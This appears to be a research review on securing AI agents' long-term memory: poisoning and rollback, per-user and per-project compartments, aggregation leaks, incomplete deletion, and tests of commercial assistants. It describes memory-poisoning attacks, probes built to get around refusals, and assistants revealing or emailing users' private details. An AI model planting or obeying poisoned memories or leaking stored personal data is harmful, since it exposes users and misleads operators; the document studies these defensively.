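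Rollback needs a snapshot from before the attack. If a company keeps old versions for 30 days, as in the earlier example schedule, and discovers a malicious entry 40 days after it was planted, every remaining snapshot may contain it. Rollback also can't stop the agent from visiting the same malicious page again.

A more selective repair removes only the false entry and whatever the agent derived from it. This preserves later notes but is hard to do completely. In an experiment by Shang and colleagues (2026), which Lin and colleagues review, an agent had learned new skills from harmful ones. Removing the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all the skills that descended from them recovered more, but not all of it. The researchers knew exactly which skills were related. A company would know this only if it had recorded the source of each entry from the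 beginning.

Suppose the IT agent saves the false claim about the software update on March 1 and installs the update on March 12, and an engineer discovers the damage on April 10. A 30-day limit deletes the claim on March 31, too late to prevent the installation. The deletion may also destroy the evidence of where the claim came from, unless a separate log records the source. Restoring the memory from February 28 would erase almost six weeks of good notes and leave the update installed, since ChronoMem doesn't undo actions outside the memory. A source check on March 12 could have prevented the installation if the software approving it refused to rely on a web page without confirmation from the supplier.

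## What does separating memories by user, project and task achieve?

A time limit controls how long an entry stays in memory, but not who can read it in the meantime. To control access, an operator needs to divide the memory into compartments that only certain users, projects or tasks can reach.

The idea comes from the need-to-know rule for government secrets, which lets a person with clearance read only the secret documents they need for their work. Under the same rule, being a trusted employee or one of the company's own agents isn't enough to receive a memory. The invented IT agent's map of the billing servers should be available only to the engineers who maintain those servers, and to the agent while it works for them.

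### A condition that an operator can test

Lin and colleagues turn part of this rule into a precise condition called principal-scoped retrieval. A principal is a person, agent or service on whose authority a memory is written or read. Each entry *m* has a list, scope(*m*), of the principals who may currently see it. When principal π asks question *q*, the search results R from memory M must satisfy

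R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}

Every entry that a memory search returns must list the requester as an allowed reader. An operator can test this by adding marked entries with known readers, asking questions as each user, and inspecting the raw search results. The test fails if any returned entry doesn't list the requester, even if the agent's final answer looks harmless.

Permission to read a memory can change, so Lin and colleagues propose testing the same history three ways: a project member keeps access, loses it, or loses and then regains it. Once the member loses access, restricted settings should no longer appear in the agent's handover notes. If the member regains access, the agent should release the settings again, but it may fail to do so if it relies on its earlier refusal.

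The condition covers stored entries but not summaries that software composes from several entries, which need a separate check. It also assumes a single reader, but an engineer allowed to see the server map could ask about it in a group chat that includes an outside contractor. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) proposes using an entry only if everyone now in the conversation belonged to the audience when the agent recorded it. If the software can't tell who is present, it uses only public entries.

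In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden entry reached the model. That result follows from the rule, so the test mainly checks that the software applies it correctly. The rule also blocks too much. If two colleagues each told the agent the same fact privately, the agent can't mention it in a chat with both of them.

### Four places to enforce it

The three fixes for leaks from a shared pool also work for compartments. Encrypting each compartment with its own key adds protection against someone who copies the files.

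| Where the operator enforces the rule | Still works if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores, each with its own login | A developer forgets a filter, or a thief gets one store's login | One account opens every store, or a thief copies a combined backup |
| Ownership filter in the search | A hostile web page tricks the model, which can't change the filter | One search route lacks the filter, or a thief copies the database |
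| Ownership check on retrieved text | The search returns someone else's entry | The check trusts a wrong label, or a thief copies the database |
| Separate encryption key for each compartment | A thief copies the disk or a backup without the keys | An intruder controls the running agent while it holds the keys |

A filter and a later check work well together because a bug in one doesn't disable the other. But both usually rely on the same ownership label, so one wrong label can defeat both. Separate stores and keys have a similar weakness if the agent saves an entry in the wrong compartment. Encryption with separate keys also protects little if the search index or summaries remain unencrypted.

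Whether a system checks permissions before or after searching also affects how useful the results are. Suppose a search finds the five closest entries and then removes four that the user isn't allowed to see. The user gets one entry, even if the next four matches were permitted. Liu avoids this in the long-term store by searching only permitted entries. *AIM* (2026) likewise enforces access in the search index, so other users' searches can't reach a private entry.

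Checking only the agent's final answer is too late, because the model has already read the forbidden entry and may have used it in a tool call. None of the four controls stops a malicious tool from collecting memories that the user is allowed to read.

In its guidance on securing agents, Microsoft recommends isolating memory by user, agent and tenant (a customer organization), with access lists, limited tokens and encryption. It advises against relying on instructions to the model to keep memories separate. An agent working under another agent should get memory only on a need-to-know basis. Microsoft warns that isolation makes systems more complex and that safety checks slow down retrieval, but gives no figures for either.

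The guidance doesn't mention separating memories by project. A company whose staff share one agent's memories, as Azure SRE Agent's users do, would have to set up that separation itself.

### Permissions that change

People change teams, so a fixed list of readers soon becomes wrong. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works out access from current permissions each time. It keeps one map showing which users may call which agents and another showing which agents may reach which databases and tools. Each memory has a permanent record of who contributed it, when, and which agents and resources produced it.

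An agent can use a memory for a user only if two conditions hold at that moment:

- The user may call every agent that helped produce the memory.
- The agent now serving the user may reach every resource that went into it.

If an engineer leaves the billing project and loses permission to call its agent, they also lose access to every memory that agent helped write, and nobody has to find and relabel the entries.

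The researchers tested how the system handled changing permissions, using five users and five collections of scientific texts. They repeatedly asked the same 100 questions while granting, then withdrawing, access. Accuracy rose as users gained access and fell as they lost it, and users reached only the agents and collections they were allowed to use. The fall in accuracy suggests that the system had stopped answering from old memories, but the researchers counted calls to agents and collections, not leaked memories.

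These two conditions wouldn't protect the engineer's medical appointment. She mentioned it in conversation, so the memory didn't come from a restricted database, and all her colleagues may call the same agent. The system also has private memory for such cases, but this protects the appointment only if the system stores it there.

### When a private memory becomes shared

Moving an entry from private to shared memory can expose many people to it at once. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a memory when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared, and when another agent reuses it.

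The sharing check gives each entry a score from 0 to 1 based on eight warning signs. The two with the most weight are where the entry came from and how it has passed between agents. Others include wording that presents the entry as reliable or pushes a particular answer. A score of 0.34 blocks sharing, while retrieval alone allows scores up to 0.48. The check also blocks entries from external sources and entries with low trust, whatever their score. Anything it blocks goes into quarantine.

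In one test with planted memories, removing the sharing check and keeping the other three lowered the agents' task success rate from 73.6% to 60.0%. The share of honest agents' final answers that drew on a planted memory and failed the task rose from 0.9% to 14.5%. Removing any other single check did less damage.

MAPLE-Guard adjusted its trust in memories using feedback from a grader that knew the correct answers, which a company would often not have. On another benchmark, removing this feedback cut the success rate from 88.4% to 67.7%.

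The sharing check is also designed to catch manipulation, not to protect confidentiality. It could well pass a trusted engineer's accurate note that nobody monitors the backups at weekends. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a similar example in which a research group's agent saves one scientist's preferred methods in a shared playbook. A colleague who asks what the group is doing could then learn about unpublished work, even though every line is true and nobody planted anything.

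A company therefore needs a second check on whether the new readers should know the information. It could test that check with fake secrets. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes hiding private facts in files with neutral names, such as a half-completed loan application called "form.txt", and then looking for those facts in other users' memories.

### Carrying the rules through to the answer

An assistant that answers messages on someone's behalf may have legitimate access to all of that person's memories but still reveal information to the wrong contact. *EP-Mem* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching the user's disclosure rules to memories and applying those rules until the answer is ready.

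The user sorts contacts into levels of trust, with separate groups for work and private life, and decides which kinds of information each group may receive. The software labels each remembered event accordingly and adds exceptions for particular people, such as a colleague who was present or a friend who must not find out, with bans overriding permissions. When a contact asks a question, the software selects the events it may disclose to them, then removes the rest or makes them less specific before the model writes its answer.

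The researchers tested this with 30 questions, adapting the answers to different recipients for a total of 94 cases. They measured how often an answer included at least one fact that the recipient shouldn't have received:

| Method | Answers with a forbidden fact |
|---|---|
| The relevant conversations, with simple instructions | 73.8% |
| Only conversations involving the recipient | 47.7% |
| EP-Mem | 18.0% |
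| EP-Mem with rules refined from past use | 13.6% |

Restricting the assistant to conversations that involved the recipient, which is close to an ordinary compartment, left leaks in almost half of the answers. EP-Mem did much better, but nearly one in five of its answers still contained forbidden information. EP-Mem also received the relevant conversations in advance, so the test excludes mistakes in finding them.

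Separating one person's memories by subject can also help. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* reports that fixed subject divisions reduced leaks between unrelated subjects in six of seven models, and that divisions that adapted to the content reduced them in all seven.

### Twelve projects and one coordinator

Suppose the company divides the IT agent's memory among twelve projects, with 200 entries and a separate key for each. A thief who steals one key and copies the whole database can read 200 of the 2,400 entries, or one twelfth. If the billing project instead holds 900 of the 2,400 entries, its key exposes 37.5% of them.

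The company then adds a coordinating agent to plan work across all twelve projects. If the coordinator has a key that opens everything, stealing that key exposes all 2,400 entries, so a thief who can choose will target it. If a thief were equally likely to get any of the thirteen keys, the average exposure would be two thirteenths of the entries, or about 15%, compared with 8% without the coordinator.

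The coordinator usually doesn't need that much access. It could ask each project's agent a specific question and receive a short answer, or get a temporary key to one project at a time. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) suggests letting a project manager's agent read summaries of a developer's work but not the underlying code changes. Temporary keys only slow an intruder down. If the coordinator opens two new projects a day, an intruder who keeps control of it can read all twelve within six days.

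### Harmless entries that reveal something together

Reading across compartments also lets someone combine entries that are harmless separately, a problem called aggregation. For example, one project's memory might record that the billing servers will move on Saturday night, another that backups pause during any server move, and a third that the security team's monitoring will be offline that Saturday. Each team needs its own entry, but an intruder who read all three would know when to attack.

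In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 288 invented cases to measure leaks that arise when an agent combines details from separate sessions. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A later session includes a public directory showing that the code stands for a counseling program at a particular clinic. The agent can then reveal where the user is going, when and why during an ordinary task such as writing a packing list.

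The agent disclosed the complete secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases across six memory systems, and in 22.9% when given the full history. A case counted only if at least two of three answers named the service, the place and the date and connected them to the user. These figures come from a small model that completed only about a fifth of the tasks at best, so they are weak evidence of how often a stronger agent would do this. They also concern one person's sessions, and nobody appears to have measured aggregation across separate projects.

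Compartments prevent this kind of joining only if no reader, agent or summary combines them. A cautious rule is to show a summary only to readers who may see every source. Sun and colleagues apply a similar limit to facts that combine several events. Liu withholds some summaries from everyone except the owner, because the software can't trace which audience each part came from.

The rule can block almost everyone from reading a summary of twelve projects, including the people the summary was meant to help. It also doesn't protect against a reader who is allowed to see each entry but shouldn't see them combined. The agent can't reliably detect this problem when it saves the first entry, because the others may not exist yet.

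Making entries harder to connect may help. When Yang and colleagues removed shared identifiers and other linking clues, the agent's disclosures could change even though the sensitive details were still visible. A company could give the same server a different placeholder in each project, but this would make it harder for engineers to notice that two faults have the same cause.

### What separation costs

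An agent that can't use another team's memories has to find the same information again. In a test by Rezazadeh and colleagues, five users asked questions about news articles through six specialized agents. Sharing memories reduced searches and tool calls by up to 61% when half of the questions overlapped and by 59% when three quarters did, with similar accuracy. All five users had full access, so a company with real restrictions would probably avoid fewer calls. Partial sharing also reduced calls in a second test with 200 business questions, but that test had no reference answers to check whether quality suffered.

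Security checks don't necessarily make an agent less capable. Without an attack, MAPLE-Guard's effect on task success ranged from −1.5 to +7.0 percentage points across five benchmarks and two models. But *GateMem* (2026) reports a consistent tension between usefulness, access control and forgetting in agents whose memory is shared by several people. It tests these agents at 2,218 points in long conversations.

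Some information belongs in every project, such as how to reach the on-call engineer. If the company copies 100 such entries into all twelve projects, it has 1,200 records to keep correct. A stolen project key exposes 300 of 2,500 distinct entries, or 12%. A common compartment that every project can read exposes the same information, but each change needs only one correction. Pointers to an official record would reduce the copying further.

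Administration also gets harder. An entry could belong to any of 4,095 combinations of the twelve projects (2¹² − 1). The company will use only a few of these, but someone has to decide which ones and update them when staff move. No published study appears to measure how much work this takes.

The most serious drawback of separating memories may be that agents miss warnings saved in other compartments. Suppose the web team's agent learns that a certificate renewal stops customers from logging in, and saves the fix in the web team's compartment. A month later, the payments team makes the same change and causes another outage. A search could tell the payments agent that a relevant entry exists elsewhere, but revealing that the entry exists can itself leak information. Liu's system replies "not found" to a direct lookup whether the entry is missing or forbidden.

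Nobody seems to have measured how many incidents happen because one team's lesson didn't reach another, either. A company could compare its own incident reports to see how often one team repeated a problem that another had already solved. It could also ask engineers to write a short warning for the common compartment after each outage, with the cause and the fix but no host names, customer details or credentials.

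## Does deleting a memory remove the information?

Compartments control who can read a memory, but sometimes nobody should be able to read it. The engineer in the invented example may use her right to have her medical appointment erased from the IT agent's store, or the company may discover that someone pasted a token into a chat. In most products, a user or operator finds the entry and deletes it, but by then the agent may have copied the information to several other places.

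### Where one message ends up

Take the example by Ameur and colleagues of the user, Alice, who told her assistant her new door code. When she asks the agent to forget the message, the code may be in all of these places:

| Place | What it holds | Why deleting the message misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, facts and profile entries | The code, in text the model wrote | They are separate records |
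| Search index | An embedding of each text | Some indexes mark an embedding as deleted but leave it in the file |
| History table | Earlier versions of memories | It keeps old text by design |
| Free database pages | The deleted record | The database frees the space without wiping it |
| Backups | The whole store on an earlier date | They were made before the request |

Even an embedding can give the code away, since researchers have shown that much of a text can be reconstructed from its embedding.

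When researchers read the code of mem0 2.2.1, they found that deleting a memory copies its old text into a history table. They then ran mem0 on six messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets, and it wrote 11 memories. They searched for memories on the topics to be forgotten and deleted all three matches. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files on disk. Malware that copied the folder would get them, even if the assistant never mentioned them again.

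Encrypting each record with its own key, and destroying the key when a user deletes the record, doesn't erase copies the model has written elsewhere. In a test with 35 planted secrets, ordinary deletion left all of them in the raw database files. Using separate keys removed those leftovers, but 14 secrets were still readable word for word in summaries and facts that the model had written. A larger model copied secrets more often, writing 60 of 71 into its own memories word for word.

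### What five commercial agents still revealed

Outsiders can't inspect the databases behind commercial assistants, so Jarin and colleagues tested the assistants by asking them questions. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, on subjects such as health, money and family, and made the details unusual so that an agent was unlikely to guess them. In about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026, they used free accounts to test ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. In some accounts, they mentioned the details naturally, for example while asking for help with an email. In others, they pasted in text containing words such as "remember", which made most of the agents store more.

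The researchers first deleted the chat history and left the saved memories in place. They then asked each product's agent about each detail and compared its answers with the list of memories shown to the user. Later they deleted everything the settings allowed, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| Agent | Details on the visible list | Details revealed by specific questions | Answers that leaked a detail after full deletion |
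|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 2.1% |

The first two columns cover the accounts that mentioned details naturally. The last column averages results across both kinds of account, and across direct questions and prompts designed to get around a refusal.

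On average, the visible lists contained 21% of the 83 details, while specific questions revealed 42%. Users could therefore see only about half of what the agents could repeat, and they couldn't select the rest for deletion. The paper's summary puts the gap between visible and stored memory at around 20%, which makes it sound smaller than it is, because the figure is in percentage points of all 83 details.

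Deletion reduced leaks but didn't stop them in any of the five systems. ChatGPT still correctly answered more than a quarter of direct questions, revealing details such as a chronic bowel disease and a work visa approval. Replika still revealed information about self-harm.

Some of these leaks may have been temporary. Providers acknowledge that deletions take time to spread through their systems, and a test after 48 hours can't distinguish a slow deletion from a failed one. Gemini's results are weak evidence of such a delay. Its option to delete all memories wasn't available, so the researchers again deleted only its chats. In the accounts that mentioned details naturally, Gemini leaked in 10.3% of answers to direct questions in the earlier test and in none this time.

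Copilot's answers also depended on how the question was worded. Before the full deletion, it denied having a user's date of birth when asked directly, then revealed it in response to a different prompt.

Gemini was the only one of the five that would send emails on its own in these tests. With its memory switched on and prompts meant to trigger a leak, it sent the detail being tested to an outside recipient in 31.9% of cases. It leaked 59 of the 83 details (71%) at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and a miscarriage. This shows that a memory missed by a deletion could reach other people as well as the user, but it isn't evidence that deletion failed, because nothing had been deleted before the test.

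### Secrets that other records give away

Aggregation also makes information harder to delete, because the remaining records may together imply what the deleted one stated. Suppose the company deletes the note that nobody monitors its backups at weekends. The agent may still have a rota with nobody listed for Saturday or Sunday, and an incident summary saying that a backup failed on a Sunday and an engineer noticed on Monday.

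Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, tested this with 456 invented secrets in 15 conversations, which averaged 2,893 turns. For each secret, the researchers marked the turns that stated it and about eight others that supported it without stating it. They checked that no supporting turn was enough by itself. After a deletion, they measured two things:

- *Native recovery* is how often the model answers a question about the secret correctly using the agent's own search.
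- *Residual recovery* is how often the same model answers correctly when it receives all the surviving records related to the secret.

In one test, the agent stored every turn separately and used a DeepSeek model:

| What the researchers deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| The turns that stated the secret | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| Those turns and the ten closest search results | 22.6% | 60.1% |
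| Those turns and ten chosen by the model from 20 search results | 10.3% | 44.3% |

After the most careful cleanup, the agent could answer questions about roughly 47 of the 456 secrets, but about 202 were still recoverable from the surviving records. An operator who checked the deletion by asking the agent would miss more than three quarters of the recoverable secrets.

If an agent doesn't mention a record after a cleanup, that is weak evidence that the record was erased. The same search software finds the records to delete and the records used to answer later questions, so it can miss a hard-to-find record both times. Someone who words the question differently, uses better search software or steals the whole memory store may still find it.

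The hardest secrets to erase were those that linked several people or companies. In one case, a user wants the agent to forget that the company hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. One record names the firm, another names its owner, and others identify her husband and his job. These records share names with the deletion request but few other words, so the search ranks many of them low. With the DeepSeek model, 72.8% of secrets that linked people or companies were still recoverable after the most careful cleanup, compared with 16.7% of those that depended on adding up several values.

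Searching more widely for turns to delete reduced recovery more than deleting more turns did. In a subset of 144 secrets, 52.1% could still be recovered after the model chose ten turns to delete from 20 search results. Deleting all 20 reduced this only to 50.7%, but choosing ten from 60 results reduced it to 39.6%. Even then, nearly half of the ten deleted turns were unrelated to the secret, so this kind of cleanup also destroys useful memories.

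Across five memory designs and four models, residual recovery after the most careful cleanup ranged from 39% to 76%. These figures probably overstate what a typical thief would learn, because the researchers gave the model the relevant records. A thief would have to find about eight turns among thousands, though with unlimited time. Zhang and colleagues also designed every secret to have a trail of evidence, and nobody yet knows how many real secrets have one.

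### Planted secrets and matched controls

An agent that gives the right answer after a deletion may have guessed. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out by running each test twice. One agent received a secret code and wrote a summary containing it, and the original record was then deleted. A matched agent went through the same steps without receiving the code.

After the deletion, a small Qwen model gave the code in response to a single direct question in 68% of cases in one set of 200 and 64% in another. The matched agents never produced it. This result is expected because the summary was a word-for-word copy of the stored records, and the model received it with every question. In a second experiment, no complete copy of the code survived, but its three parts remained in separate records with a public rule for joining them. Three small models reconstructed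 the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

A model's failure to reveal information does not show that the information has been deleted. In another test, the complete code was in the memory, yet the Qwen model gave it in only 54% to 59% of cases. A check based on one question would have wrongly counted the rest as successful deletions.

Scoring can hide leaks too. With one answer format, the scoring software recorded no recovery from the other two models, although about three quarters of their replies in one set contained the code. The code was in a part of the reply that the software didn't read. Anyone testing a deletion should search the full replies as well as the parsed answers.

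Saleh and colleagues also tested two remedies. Deleting every summary that drew on the original record and rebuilding those summaries from the remaining records reduced recovery to zero. A filter that stopped the agent from saving the code again did not remove the copy already in memory.

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of deleting random strings planted in conversations. When the agent stored only key facts, deleting the original text left the string recoverable in 21% of cases with one model, the same rate as deleting nothing, and in 22% with another. Rewriting the summary from cleaned text, removing the string from every layer of memory, and replacing it with a redaction mark each reduced recovery to zero.

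In this study, storing summaries of key facts instead of full conversations cut successful extraction by about 60%, because many of the strings never made it into the summaries. But when a summary did include a string, a simple deletion missed that copy.

The zeros in this study are much better than the 39% to 76% in *MEMCUT* because the tasks were different. Software can find every exact copy of a random string, and the string can't be inferred from other messages. A real deletion request is more likely to concern a divorce or a security weakness, which people mention in many different ways. The deletion test also covered only 50 conversations.

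### Making everything derived from a message unreadable

LinEra, the scheme by Ameur and colleagues, avoids having to find the copies. It encrypts every memory in such a way that destroying one key also makes everything derived from that memory unreadable. It works in five steps:

1. **Record the sources.** When the model writes a memory, the software lists everything in the model's prompt as a source.
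2. **Give each message a key.** The software computes this key from a master secret.
3. **Compute later keys from earlier ones.** The key to a derived memory depends on the keys of all its sources.
4. **Encrypt the search index the same way.** The software stores embeddings in groups, and the key to each group depends on the keys of all its members.
5. **Destroy a key.** To forget a message, the software changes the master secret so that it can no longer produce that message's key but can still produce the others. It then rebuilds any affected group of embeddings without the forgotten entries.

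For a derived memory *d* with *m* sources, the key is in simplified form

k(d) = H(k₁, k₂, …, kₘ, r(d))

where k₁ to kₘ are the keys of its sources, r(d) is a value computed from the master secret for that memory alone, and H is a function that is practical to compute only if every input is known. If Alice's message loses its key, nobody can compute the keys to the summary and the fact that drew on it, or to the profile entry that drew on the summary. Copies in old backups become unreadable too.

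In the test with 71 secrets, an attacker with every file and the current keys recovered 70 after ordinary deletion, 67 when each record had its own key, and none with LinEra.

### The cost of LinEra

LinEra counts all of the model's input as a source, even the parts it didn't use, so it also erases memories unrelated to the forgotten message. If each original turn has a probability *p* of being forgotten, and a memory has *f* source turns, either directly or through earlier memories, its chance of surviving is about (1 − *p*)ᶠ. When *p* is 1%, a memory with four source turns has a 96% chance of surviving, and one with 180 has a 16% chance.

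Ameur and colleagues tested this by forgetting a random 1% of turns in ten long conversations. In one version, the model summarized whole sessions and also read earlier summaries. In the other, it extracted facts from four turns at a time. They measured answer quality with F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an answer's words match the correct answer, and counted only questions whose evidence had not been forgotten.

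| | Whole-session summaries | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of original turns behind a memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Derived memories erased | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| F1 before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| F1 after forgetting | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| F1 after rewriting the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

Small windows were better on every measure in the table, but they produced nearly twice as many memories, and the model copied secrets into those memories slightly more often. An attacker who can read the store would therefore find more in it until someone asks for a deletion.

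Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages restored the quality of the answers. For the whole-session version, this meant summarizing 169 sessions again, which took 19 minutes, compared with milliseconds for the deletion itself.

More memories became unreadable with mem0's normal settings, which show the model the last ten messages whenever it writes. In a test with 60 messages, LinEra left only three of 130 memories readable. An operator could reduce this loss by counting only the three closest items in the prompt as sources, but with whole-session summaries this exposed the topics of 13 of the 71 secrets.

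LinEra's guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The software sees the model's whole prompt. If a tool adds text from another store without reporting it, the list of sources is incomplete.
- No copy of the old master secret survives. If a backup includes it, a thief could use it to unlock the backed-up memories.
- Nobody copied the information out of the system before the request.
- The model did not learn the information during training, since LinEra doesn't change the model.
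- No other message repeats or implies the information.

The last assumption excludes the problem that *MEMCUT* measures. LinEra would erase the message stating who owns the firm and everything derived from that message. But if the contract, the company filing and the dinner records arrived as separate messages, they would remain readable, and an operator would have to identify and erase them too.

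### Testing whether a deletion worked

Lin and colleagues propose a criterion called *verified forgetting*. The tester chooses a limit before starting, then checks that questions and other probes recover the deleted information no more often than that limit. For each piece of information X that the agent should forget, the condition is

Pr[Expose(q, F(M)) = 1] ≤ ε

Here M is the memory, F deletes X from it, and q is a probe drawn at random from a chosen set. Expose equals 1 if the probe recovers X, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of recovery. Setting ε in advance prevents a tester from measuring a 10% recovery rate and then deciding that it is acceptable.

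The tester also has to state which stores the test covers, what access the prober has and how many attempts they get. The same probes should run before the deletion, to show that they can find the information when it is there, and again after someone restores an old snapshot.

Suppose the company wants to show that probes reveal the engineer's medical appointment less than 1% of the time. If 299 independent probes all fail to reveal it, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If it ran only 50 probes and all failed, it could be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 6%.

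Whether a cleanup passes depends heavily on what the tester can access. After the most careful cleanup in the DeepSeek example, average recovery was 10.3% when the tester used only the agent's own search and 44.3% when the tester could read all the related records. With a recovery limit of 15%, the cleanup would pass the first test but fail the second. A company worried about theft should therefore test the files and backups as well as the agent's answers.

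The average success rate can also be low when one question always works. If one of 200 probes always reveals the appointment and the others never do, the average is 0.5% and the deletion passes a 1% limit. Anyone who knew that question would get the answer every time, so the company should treat any successful probe as a leak to fix, even when the average is below the limit.

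## What should an agent remember, forget or keep apart?

Some companies and researchers working on agent memory want an agent to store very little and look things up when it needs them. Others want it to remember as much as possible, because an agent that knows its user's history can do more. Security researchers have proposed a compromise in which the agent may remember a lot, but its operator must be able to trace, restrict, undo and erase what it stores.

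### Store little and look things up again

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that keep lightweight references, such as file paths, stored queries and web links, and load the information itself only when a task needs it. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, analyzes large databases this way without loading them in full. Anthropic's main reason is that a model recalls the contents of its context window less accurately as the window fills up. Reading the current file also avoids relying on an outdated index.

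*MemoWM* (2026) proposes a similar principle for agents that operate websites and computer interfaces. Once an agent has learned how its environment usually behaves, it should store only what it can't safely recover and what matters for future tasks. The invented IT agent would record the odd setting that once stopped a server from restarting, but not a normal restart.

These arguments are about performance, but the approach also improves security, since nobody can steal a note that the agent never wrote. But Anthropic concedes that looking things up is slower and that an agent can waste effort on dead ends, so Claude Code loads a file of standing notes at the start and searches for the rest.

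### Keep a rich memory

OpenAI argues that continuity makes an assistant useful. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that builds ChatGPT's memory from many conversations. In one example, a user asks what to buy to use automatic flash with an underwater camera. With memory, ChatGPT recommends a trigger that fits the user's camera and housing, whereas without it, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible.

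OpenAI's process also updates outdated notes. If a memory records that the user is going to Singapore in July, the process rewrites it after the trip to show that the user went there.

林 (2026), in *Altman要GPT讀懂你的人生*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described his ideal as a small reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context, covering every conversation, email and book in a person's life. Altman said at the time that this wasn't yet possible, and 林 found no basis in the public transcripts for a rumor that it would arrive within six months.

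Forgetting can also be dangerous. In a hypothetical example from Tech Policy Press, a user tells an agent to forget a peanut allergy, asks it months later to order lunch, and ends up in the hospital.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, compared notes with lookup on 3,075 questions from three public benchmarks. A model wrote up to 4,096 bytes of notes on each history without knowing the questions. The lookup returned up to 4,096 bytes of the original conversation. These are the scores out of 100 for a DeepSeek model:

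| What the model could use | LongMemEval-S | LoCoMo | PersonaMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 8.0 | 16.7 | 45.7 |
| Notes | 38.8 | 39.7 | 58.1 |
| Lookup | 41.0 | 52.4 | 56.9 |
| Notes and lookup | 59.8 | 55.2 | 59.6 |
| Complete history | 66.8 | 53.5 | 62.6 |

Combining notes with lookup worked better than using either alone on all three benchmarks, though only slightly on PersonaMem. On LoCoMo, the combination also did slightly better than giving the model the complete history, with about 7% as much text to read, so an agent can work well without reading its whole history.

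However, the lookup searched a saved transcript of everything the user had said. This is no safer than a rich memory, because a thief could copy the transcript too. Looking things up protects a company only if the source has its own access controls and is one the company needs anyway, such as its server inventory.

### Keep memory, but make it governable

Lin and colleagues call their proposal Verifiable Memory Governance. It has five requirements, and a system passes only if it meets all of them at the same time:

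| Requirement | What the operator must show | What a tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Write authorization | Every entry has an authenticated source that was allowed to write it | How many planted entries get in |
| Provenance visibility | An auditor can trace every entry to its origin, through any summaries | Share of entries with a complete trail |
| Principal-scoped retrieval | A search returns only entries the requester may see | Leaks between users |
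| Rollbackability | The operator can restore an earlier state without undoing later erasures or access changes | Accuracy and speed of restoration |
| Verified forgetting | Deleted information stays below a set rate of recovery | Recovery after deletion |

Their minimum score for usefulness also applies, so an operator can't pass by switching memory off.

One suggested test uses a project assistant that has stored a restricted release configuration. The tester deletes the configuration, restores an older snapshot and checks whether the information comes back. The tester then requests a release that needs a different, still permitted configuration, to check that the assistant can still do its job.

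Some experimental evidence supports checking entries before the agent saves them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues replayed 130 edits that a DeepSeek model had proposed to a set of linked project records. Accepting every edit introduced new errors in 13 cases, while accepting an edit only if it and everything it depended on passed a check introduced none. But another model's 114 edits did no damage even without the check, so the rule only held back some correct updates. The checker also had the exact rules for a valid record, which a company's checker usually wouldn't have.

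No system has yet been shown to meet all five requirements. A survey by Lin and colleagues compared the published designs of two memory systems, mem0 and MemOS, and found that mem0's design doesn't specify write authorization or rollback. MemOS, which shares some authors with the survey, describes suitable features, but they still need testing under attack. A pilot by Ding and colleagues found that current memory software doesn't expose some of the information needed to judge how well an operator controls it.

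The controls also have drawbacks. Microsoft, which recommends many of the same measures, warns that operators must balance detailed logs against privacy and data minimization.

More basically, these requirements don't determine what is worth storing. A service account token could have a known source, a short list of readers and a working delete button, and still be a bad thing to keep.

### A rule for one memory at a time

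Lin, Zhu and colleagues give a condition for choosing between storing information and storing a pointer to it. If the agent always uses the information correctly, and using a stored copy costs nothing, storing the information is worthwhile when

cost of storing it ≤ cost of storing a pointer + *p* × (*r* + *q* × *L*)

Here *p* is the chance that the agent will need the information, *r* is the effort of looking it up, *q* is the chance that the lookup fails, and *L* is the loss if it does.

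This condition leaves out theft. A sentence costs almost nothing to store, so for a single memory the storage costs can drop out and the risk of theft can take their place. A company should then keep an item for another period if

*p* × *C* > *t* × *H*

*C* is the cost of relearning the item, including any loss if the agent can't relearn it. *t* is the chance that someone steals the store during the period, and *H* is the extra harm the theft does if the store contains this item.

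These invented figures cover a 90-day period. The IT agent has a 90% chance of needing the certificate fix again, and working it out from scratch would cost $2,000 in staff time and downtime, so keeping the fix is worth $1,800. A thief who read it would do an extra $5,000 of harm. The note that nobody monitors the backups at weekends has a 10% chance of being useful, and asking a manager would cost $300, so keeping the note is worth $30. A thief who read it would do an extra $200,000 of harm.

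| Chance of theft | Expected harm from the fix | Verdict | Expected harm from the backup note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.50 | Keep | $20 | Keep |
| 1% | $50 | Keep | $2,000 | Delete |
| 40% | $2,000 | Delete | $80,000 | Delete |

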